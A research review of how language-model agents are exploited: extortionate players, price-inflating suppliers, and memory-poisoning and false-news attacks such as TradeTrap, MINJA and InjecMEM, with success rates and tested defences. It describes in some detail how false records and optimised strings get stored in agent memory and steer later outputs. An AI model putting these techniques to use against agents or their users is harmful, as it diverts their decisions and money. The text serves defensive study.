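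Two players who both use Press and Dyson's fixed rule never escape mutual defection. These agents, however, could still respond to each other's pressure, and training could change their rules. Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could produce cooperation among large models that learn in context, because those models also train on varied data. But a language-model agent's parameters stay fixed while it plays, so two deployed agents could reach the second step, where one exploits the other's adaptation, without the further training that led to cooperation in the third.

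### Whether language models recognise extortion

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested language models against four scripted opponents: strong and mild versions of an extortionate strategy and of a generous one. The generous opponents were designed to sustain mutual cooperation. The researchers ran 50 games against each opponent, each lasting 30 rounds with the standard payoffs. The agents started with no record and had to recognise the opponent from its play. The models included instruction-tuned ones, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B, and reasoning models, such as Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model.

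One of their measures is the cooperation rate against generous opponents minus the rate against extortionate ones. Another compares what an agent does after two different rounds:

chance of cooperating after mutual cooperation − chance of cooperating after being exploited.

Tit-for-tat scores 1 on the second measure, and an agent that always cooperates scores 0 on both.

Jung and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were often reluctant to retaliate, a tendency they call passive compliance. Reasoning models tended to give too much weight to immediate payoffs and abandoned cooperation that would have brought higher payoffs later. A short reminder to maximise the total payoff across all rounds made several of them more willing to return cooperation. The reminder gave them no new information about the opponent, so these models could already reciprocate but had not looked far enough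 ahead.

Jung and colleagues base their measures on how people behave, and people tend to punish extorters. The measures are less suitable for judging whether an agent plays well. An agent that keeps cooperating with an extorter whose rule never changes earns the most it can, but it scores 0 for telling extortionate and generous partners apart. An agent that punishes the extorter scores higher but earns less. Punishment could raise its earnings only if the extorter might give in, and the four opponents were scripted, so they couldn't. An agent that always defects also scores 0, so readers need the cooperation rates to tell a compliant agent from a hostile one.

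### Suppliers with lasting price floors

A trading partner can shape an agent's expectations through the prices it accepts. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents ran online shops for a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000. They bought stock from 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. A fixed program set each supplier's prices and decided whether to accept an offer. A language model only put these decisions into words, so an eloquent agent couldn't talk a supplier below its limit.

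Each supplier has a reservation price, or floor, for each product, which stays the same all year and is hidden from the agent. But a supplier that once sold at ¥103 can't have a floor above ¥103, so the lowest price paid so far is an upper limit on the floor. An agent should therefore open the next negotiation at or below its best earlier price.

The agent has to remember that price on its own, because the program doesn't show it past deals again and deletes the oldest messages whenever the prompt reaches 120,000 tokens. The agent can save up to 20 notes in persistent memory. A supplier's language model receives its full deal history with the agent, but this history affects only the supplier's messages, not its prices.

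Fan and colleagues measured whether agents held on to good prices in 8,647 repeat orders from honest suppliers. They compared each new price with the lowest price the agent had already obtained from that supplier for that product, and averaged the overpayment. They then shuffled the order of the agent's prices many times and divided the actual overpayment by the average overpayment across the shuffled versions. A score of 1 means the agent did no better than chance. For example, an agent that paid ¥140, then ¥120, then ¥110 would score 0, while one that paid the same prices in reverse order would score about 1.7.

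Sixteen of the 18 models scored above 1, and the median for all 18 was 1.37, so most agents tended to pay more as the year went on. Only Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-Preview (0.83) and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.92) did better than chance, and only the first did so clearly. Fan and colleagues mostly work for Alibaba, some of them on the team that develops Qwen, so independent replication of this result would be valuable. They give three possible reasons why the other models didn't improve: the program deleted old prices, the agents barely used their notes, and no training took place during the year. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

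An agent that remembers a past price may still agree to pay more. In one negotiation, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent wanted 50 units of a medicine and reminded the supplier that it had paid ¥103.11 last time, which was correctly recorded in its prompt. The supplier's hidden minimum price was ¥101.27. The agent offered ¥102, then ¥103.11 and then ¥110, while the supplier came down from ¥131.44 to ¥116.74. The agent accepted ¥116.74, which was ¥13.63 more than it had paid before. The price never returned to its earlier level in later orders.

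### Accurate records of dishonest suppliers

Three of the five kinds of fraudulent supplier have inflated floors: those that offer paid memberships, those that promise large discounts on the next order and those that invent deadlines. Their floors can be up to 1.5 times those of honest suppliers, subject to a cap for each product category. After the cap, the average floor is about 22% too high. Their opening quotes look the same as other suppliers'.

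For the medicine in the example, both an honest and a dishonest supplier would open at around ¥149.81. The honest one could go down to ¥101.27, but the dishonest one would never go below ¥110.26. An agent that bargained the dishonest supplier down to ¥110.26 would have cut the price by 26%. If it then tried and failed to get a lower price, it would correctly record ¥110.26 as the best price it could get from this supplier. It would still pay ¥449.50 more for every order of 50 units than it would at the honest supplier's lowest price. If it also used ¥110.26 as its target with an honest supplier, it could overpay there too.

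The repeat-order scores cover only honest suppliers, so we don't know how often agents fell into this trap. But Fan and colleagues report that agents kept returning to dishonest suppliers. Of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved a supplier and product that the agent had dealt with at least twice. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers also made up a larger share of completed negotiations later in the year than earlier.

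Most of the money went to the other two kinds of fraudulent supplier, which charge honest prices but deliver too little or send defective goods. In one case, a GPT-5.5 agent bought 12 smartphones at ¥720 each. Eighteen days later it checked its records, which showed four sold and none returned, then praised the supplier's "clean return history" and ordered 20 more at ¥740. The records were complete and correct at the time, but the agent had checked too early, because customers' returns take three to seven days to arrive. Within ten days, half of the phones sold from the first batch were coming back.

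Spending on fraudulent suppliers ranged from 0.1% of the purchasing budget for Claude Opus 4.7 to 20.1% for Qwen3.5-Plus, but it varied so much between runs that the ranking of the models is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 18.5% of its budget on fraudulent suppliers and still finished with ¥1.43 million, the most of any model. Avoiding exploitation and making money are therefore different skills, at least in a market where most suppliers are honest and even the fraudulent ones usually deliver most of the goods.

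### Reconstructing another player's rule

To exploit an agent's habits, a counterpart first has to find out what they are. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can identify a player's habits from records of play. The players were 75 hidden programs for five games, including poker and a game in which snakes compete for food. In each of five rounds, a model saw 20 records of a program's games and wrote its own program to imitate it. The model could also design up to five opponents per round to test how the hidden program would react.

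The researchers scored the imitation by how closely its actions matched those of the hidden program in new games. If *D*<sub>0</sub> is the average difference for a simple starting program and *D* is the smallest average difference that the model achieved in any round, the score is

1 − *D*/*D*<sub>0</sub>.

An imitation that reduced the difference from 0.50 to 0.14 would score 72%. GPT-5 had the highest average score of the 12 models, also 72%, and GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest, 34%. In the snake game, one model inferred that its target ruled out unsafe moves, then headed for the nearest food, and moved vertically when two routes were equally short.

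The test opponents helped the stronger models most. They reduced DeepSeek v4 Pro's average difference from 0.26 to 0.20, but GPT-5's only from 0.16 to 0.15. Replacing the raw records with summaries raised GPT-5.4-mini's difference from 0.23 to 0.35. But in a strategy game called Halite, GPT-5 came closer to the target with summaries (0.20) than with raw records (0.37 without test opponents and 0.31 with them).

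Rahmani and colleagues also gave models the reconstructed programs and asked them to write strategies against the originals. The reconstructions helped weaker models most, because those models had struggled to design good strategies without them.

These results show that an observer can learn a lot about a player from a record of its games, and that a detailed record often helps more than a summary. They don't measure the benefit of keeping old records, because no model had to work with its earlier ones deleted. The hidden programs had fixed code, whereas a language-model agent may change its approach after reading new notes or messages. The observers could also test their targets without risk. In a real negotiation, an observer that makes an unusual offer as a test could lose a deal or reveal what it is trying to learn.

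### Defences

An agent can detect an inflated price floor by checking prices elsewhere. E-Commerce Bench has at least seven honest suppliers in every product category, and a message takes 30 minutes of the agent's simulated working day whether it goes to one supplier or ten. The agent can't tell from opening quotes which suppliers are dishonest, so it has to bargain with several before comparing them. It should also record which supplier each price came from, so that it doesn't mistake one seller's limit for the market's. Fan and colleagues' benchmark allows this comparison, but they did not test how much money it saves.

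The pace of bargaining is another clue, though an agent that accepts the first quote can't observe it. Suppliers with inflated floors lowered their price by 0.8% to 1.7% of the product's market value with each counter-offer, while honest ones lowered it by 3.9% to 9.9%. On a product worth ¥200, that is about ¥2 to ¥3 at a time instead of ¥8 to ¥20.

Price checks don't help against suppliers that charge a fair price and then cheat on delivery. In one case, an agent ordered 150 packs of medicine and received 103, but never compared the delivery notice with its order. The smartphone buyer would have protected itself by waiting until the usual return period had passed before ordering again. These checks require only records of what the agent ordered, what arrived and when, so the agent doesn't have to judge whether the supplier seems trustworthy.

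In repeated games, an agent can limit how far it adapts, for example by deciding in advance to stop cooperating with any counterpart that keeps more than a certain share of the gains, even if cooperating would earn it more in the long run. To apply such a rule, it has to compare both players' scores. A victim that looks only at its own score would see 1.91 points a round as an improvement on 1 and miss that the other player is getting 3.73.

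The agent loses points under this rule if the extorter never gives in, and the rule deters only counterparts that know about it. An agent that wants to deter extortion may therefore benefit from a policy that others can infer from its past play. Ignoring the record altogether would be too strict. In the experiments by Weis and colleagues, agents that had no need to adapt to the record ended up in mutual defection, while those that adapted, and could therefore be extorted, learned to cooperate.

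## Tests of manipulation through false records

In memory poisoning, an attacker places false or hostile records in an agent's persistent memory to change its later decisions. Unlike an extortionate player or a dishonest supplier, the attacker doesn't have to play or trade with the agent. Liu and colleagues used invented rounds of cooperation only as an experimental tool, but their results suggest that agents act on false entries.

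### Why a false record outlasts a false message

When a seller lies about its costs, the lie affects that negotiation, and the buyer can discount it because the transcript shows that it came from the seller. Suppose the buyer's agent has a false note in its memory that gives 25 as the lowest price this seller has ever accepted. The agent may load that note every time the two meet, long after the attacker has gone. The note also looks like the agent's own experience, so the agent has no obvious reason to doubt it. If several users share the memory, the note can mislead all of them.

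*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between software agents, adds that poisoning may be hard to detect because the agent's behaviour changes gradually. Besides messages and documents, attackers can use tool output or text attached to a transaction, if the agent stores it. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a compromised tool that passes the agent a hostile email, which stays in the agent's memory even after the tool is repaired.

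A false record in memory can do harm only if the program retrieves it and the model acts on it. Researchers have tested how often both happen, but they gave attackers very different access, so the attacks' success rates aren't directly comparable.

### Writing directly to the store

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker the most access. It replayed one October's prices for about 100 US stocks to two trading agents, each starting with $5,000. The "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and next steps, while the "procedural" agent followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and execution. Both read their holdings from files kept on disk between trading sessions.

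The attack periodically added invented trades to these files. The false entries showed the agent selling its holdings and buying other stocks, with timestamps and prices taken from real market data. In the next session, the agent planned its trades around holdings it didn't have. The attack did not change the agent's instructions, market data or order system.

The adaptive agent's return for the month fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, or from a gain of about $390 to one of $94. The procedural agent's return fell from 0.99% to −0.17%. The losses built up gradually, and the adaptive agent's returns became less volatile, so an owner watching for sudden swings would have had little warning.

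The next table compares the poisoning with the study's other main attacks. It shows returns for the month, in per cent.

| Attack | Adaptive, before | Adaptive, after | Procedural, before | Procedural, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 11.59 | 5.26 | – | 5.83 |
| Rewritten instructions | 7.81 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Invented trades in the position files | 7.81 | 1.88 | 0.99 | −0.17 |
| False holdings at every check | 7.81 | 9.83 | 0.91 | −61.02 |

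The 61% loss came from false account readings, not poisoned memory. The attacker changed what the agent saw whenever it checked its holdings, while a correct record remained elsewhere. The procedural agent kept seeing shares it did not own and kept selling them. The simulation allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and loses money if the price rises, so these sales lost money in the rising market. The adaptive agent saw no holding in one stock and kept buying it. It earned more than it would have without the attack, but only by taking risks it hadn't chosen, which means the damage can be missed if only returns are measured.

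Yan and colleagues conclude that procedural agents resist false news but are highly vulnerable to corrupted records. Their test with corrupted records doesn't show that procedural agents are especially vulnerable, since the procedural agent lost 1.2 percentage points and the adaptive agent lost 5.9. The evidence that procedural agents resist false news is also weak, because the paper describes the procedural agent's 5.83% return in that test as close to normal, but its normal return in the other tests was below 1%.

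All these figures cover a single month and come without any measure of variation between runs. The adaptive agent kept an average of 26% of its money in its largest holding, so luck could have changed its return considerably. If the simulator counted the invented trades as real when it valued the portfolio, they could also have caused some of the poisoning loss, regardless of what the agent decided.

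### Ordinary queries to a shared memory

Most outsiders can't edit an agent's files, but an attack called MINJA needs only an ordinary user's access. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attack requires an agent that stores past queries with the reasoning it wrote in response, in a memory shared by all users. When a new query arrives, the program retrieves the three to five most similar records as examples for the agent to follow.

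The attacker wants the agent to replace one thing with another, such as one patient's data with another's. The attacker asks ordinary questions about the first patient but adds a false reason to look up the second. The agent repeats this reason in its reasoning, and the program stores the result. The attacker then gradually shortens the false explanation, relying on the stored examples to make up for what is missing. Eventually, the memory contains ordinary-looking questions paired with the wrong reasoning. When another user asks about the first patient, the program retrieves these records and the agent follows them.

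Dong and colleagues tested nine substitutions in each of the following settings:

| Task and substitution | Model | False records successfully stored | Later queries that followed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, another patient | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical records, another medication | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, another product | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, another product | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
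| Multiple-choice questions, another answer | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions, another answer | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The shopping results are the most relevant to markets, because a seller could use such an attack to divert a rival's customers. The shopping agent stored only purchases that the user had approved, but this didn't prevent the attack, because the attacker was also a user. In the medical and shopping tests, performance on unrelated queries fell by less than two percentage points on average, so an operator who checked only general performance would probably miss the attack.

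However, the conditions favoured the attacker. In the medical and shopping tests, there were 15 attack queries for every 50 ordinary ones, none of which concerned the patient, medication or product under attack. A popular product would have many genuine records, which would compete with the false ones for the few places among the retrieved examples.

Even unrelated records sometimes reduced attack success, but not reliably enough to serve as a defence by themselves. In a test of three patient substitutions, attack success fell from 68.9% with 25 ordinary queries to 31.1% with 100. For three product substitutions with GPT-4o, it barely changed, from 98.9% to 97.8%.

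### A single interaction

InjecMEM, which Tian and colleagues published in August 2026, needs only one interaction to plant a record. The first part of its message contains words related to a broad topic, such as health or finance, so that the agent retrieves the record when someone asks about that topic. The second part is a short string, chosen by an optimisation program, that is meant to make the model give a fixed reply wherever the record appears in a long prompt.

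The optimisation requires access to the model's parameters, so the attacker needs either a target with public weights or a closely related model. The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the MemoryOS memory system. The fixed reply was an insult, which let the researchers measure control over the output without producing dangerous advice.

The program retrieved the false record for 46.5% of later questions on the topic, and the model then gave the fixed reply 76.6% of the time. The overall success rate was therefore 0.465 × 0.766, or 35.6%. With another memory system, MemGPT, it was 18.1%. Three existing attacks tested on MemoryOS never produced the fixed reply.

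The 46.5% is an average of three measures taken over different numbers of questions. The program retrieved the record for 61.4% of first questions on the topic, 42.6% of the first ten and 35.4% of the first fifty. These figures imply a rate of about 34% for questions 11 to 50, so retrieval fell early and then levelled off. If the model's response rate stayed the same, one interaction would have determined about 14 of the next 50 answers (50 × 0.354 × 0.766). However, the researchers added only conversations on other topics after the attack, and new conversations on the same topic might have displaced the false record sooner.

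The attack does not transfer easily between models. A string optimised for the 7-billion-parameter model also worked on a fine-tuned copy, but never on the versions with 3 or 14 billion parameters. Optimising the string on two smaller models from the same family raised success on the largest version to 64.2% when the program retrieved the record. A message that joined separate strings for three model families worked on all three, with success rates of 66% to 78% after retrieval.

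The memory system also has to store the string exactly. An agent that compacts conversations before saving them might destroy the string, though Tian and colleagues did not test this. Compaction would offer less protection against a false claim in plain language, because a summary could keep the claim and omit who made it. The experiment doesn't show that the method could produce a harmful trade, which would have to match the order system's format and pass any checks.

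### False news and the agent's next move

A false message can also manipulate an agent without entering its memory. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) assumed an attacker who could only post text that a trading agent might read as news. Their main agent used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 US stocks. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the action or quantity the agent would otherwise have chosen.

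Text that tried to give the agent new instructions succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 62% for false market information. The agent's task was to act on market information, so a false report didn't have to override any of its rules. Attacks on instructions did much more damage in TradeTrap, where the attacker rewrote the agent's actual instructions rather than placing instruction-like text alongside the news.

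A fake panel of technical indicators succeeded 91% of the time when the agent was about to hold, but only 12% of the time when it was about to buy. Wang and Saxena explain that the panel can create a reason to trade but can't overturn a purchase that the real indicators support. But they also describe the panel as signalling a rising price. If the agent already planned to buy, its purchase would be consistent with the panel, yet the test would count the manipulation as a failure. The 12% therefore doesn't show that the agent recognised the panel as false.

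Reports of specific events were the most effective. Two of them, one about an arrested chief executive and one about a finance chief who admitted inflating revenue, changed the agent's decision for all 15 stocks. In a smaller test with one stock, removing either the named source or the signs of urgency from the arrest report reduced its success rate from 100% to zero. The agent responded to how credible the report looked and had no way to check whether it was true.

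When false information reaches the agent can therefore matter as much as what it says. A post is most useful to the attacker if the agent reads it just before a decision the post can change. A false record stored in memory could remain there until such a decision comes up, and could affect several decisions. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, one false post changed the value of a $10,000 account by an average of $30 or $125, depending on whether the news was good or bad. Repeated posts predicting a rise added an average of $1,309 in a rising market, while repeated bad news cost $309. A single attack on an agent's memory might have the same effect as repeated posts, but the study did not test this.

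### Attempts outside the laboratory

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant preferences in the memories of AI assistants by hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking such a button opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in through the web address. The prompt contains both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

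These numbers are evidence of attempts, but they don't show how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the instructions or whether anyone received different recommendations. The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) also describes the links as attempts to influence what assistants remember and recommend over time. If the links work, they could give a seller an advantage before a buyer's agent has compared any offers.

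False news has moved real markets, although the best-known case predates language-model agents. Wang and Saxena recall that in 2013, hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. The case shows how quickly traders can react to a false message, but not whether a poisoned memory would affect a market in the same way.

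### What the defences can and can't stop

Giving each user a separate memory would block the main route that MINJA uses, since an attacker's records would no longer reach other users. Dong and colleagues argue that an attacker could still get in by taking over a victim's account, but they didn't test the defence or this way around it. Separate memories also don't help when the false record comes through the user's own session, as it does with the assistant links, a hostile email or a message from the other side in a negotiation. They would also prevent an agent from using what it learns from one user's tasks to help another.

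Records of origin could help an agent distinguish what it observed from what someone told it. Mao and colleagues propose labelling every memory entry with its source, its time and a cryptographic fingerprint of its context, and rejecting entries from untrusted sources. They give no experimental results for this defence. A record can be false even if its label proves who wrote it. The label also has to identify everyone who influenced the entry. In MINJA, the agent itself writes the false reasoning, so a label naming only the agent would make the record look trustworthy. A link that passes a hidden instruction to an assistant creates a similar problem if the program attributes the instruction to the user who clicked.

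For holdings and payments, a program can compare the agent's record with the one kept by the exchange or broker. This should expose invented trades like those in TradeTrap, because the exchange would have no matching transactions. Yan and colleagues recommend checks of this kind but did not measure how well they work. The program must get the exchange's record through a channel the attacker doesn't control. In the test that produced the 61% loss, the attacker had altered the channel through which the agent read its balances, so a check through that channel would have returned the same false balances. An exchange's ledger also can't be used to confirm whether a supplier is honest or whether a counterpart made a promise.

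Deleting records after a set time would limit how long poisoned memory can do harm. But Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can insert the record just before the victim uses the agent. An agent may also copy an old claim into a new note, which would delay the claim's deletion unless the program keeps the original date. Expiry also removes true records of past defections, so a counterpart that defected could wait for the record to be deleted.

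Researchers have tested filters more than the other defences, with mixed results. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious queries before the agent handled them. One version of the filter looked for the substitutions typical of attacks on medical agents, and the other for any potential risk.

| Setting | Attacks flagged, medical filter | Attacks flagged, general filter | Ordinary queries wrongly flagged, general filter |
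|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, patient swapped | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| Medical, medication swapped | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The general filter did well in the medication setting, catching 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 6% of ordinary queries, but it would have made the agent almost unusable in the patient setting. The medical filter unsurprisingly failed on shopping attacks, since it was not designed for them. A filter written for shopping might do better, but its designer would have to know what kind of attack to expect.

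Tian and colleagues instead filtered records as the program retrieved them. Three common detectors only lowered the attack's overall success rate from 35.6% to between 26.7% and 29.8%. They may have missed the optimised string, the most suspicious part of each malicious record, because they processed only a limited amount of each record and the attack places a long topical passage before the string. A fourth filter removed text that was statistically unusual according to a small language model. It stopped every attack but also blocked 71.8% of harmless records. This filter would probably be less effective against MINJA or invented trades, which don't need unusual text.

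No text-only filter can distinguish a well-written false report from a true one. Wang and Saxena reduced the success rate of false news from 75% to 9% by having three analyst agents assess the situation separately and a fourth combine their views before the trader acted. When the analysts debated each other instead, the rate stayed at 74%. The test involved news rather than memory, and the safeguard might fail if every analyst read the same poisoned records.

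Another proposed defence is to limit how far a single unverified item can change the agent's trading position. Ordinary program code can enforce this limit, so it works even if the agent believes the false information. Against poisoned memory, the limit would have to apply to the record's total effect over time. If it applied only to each trade, the same false record could return in later sessions and move the position further each time.
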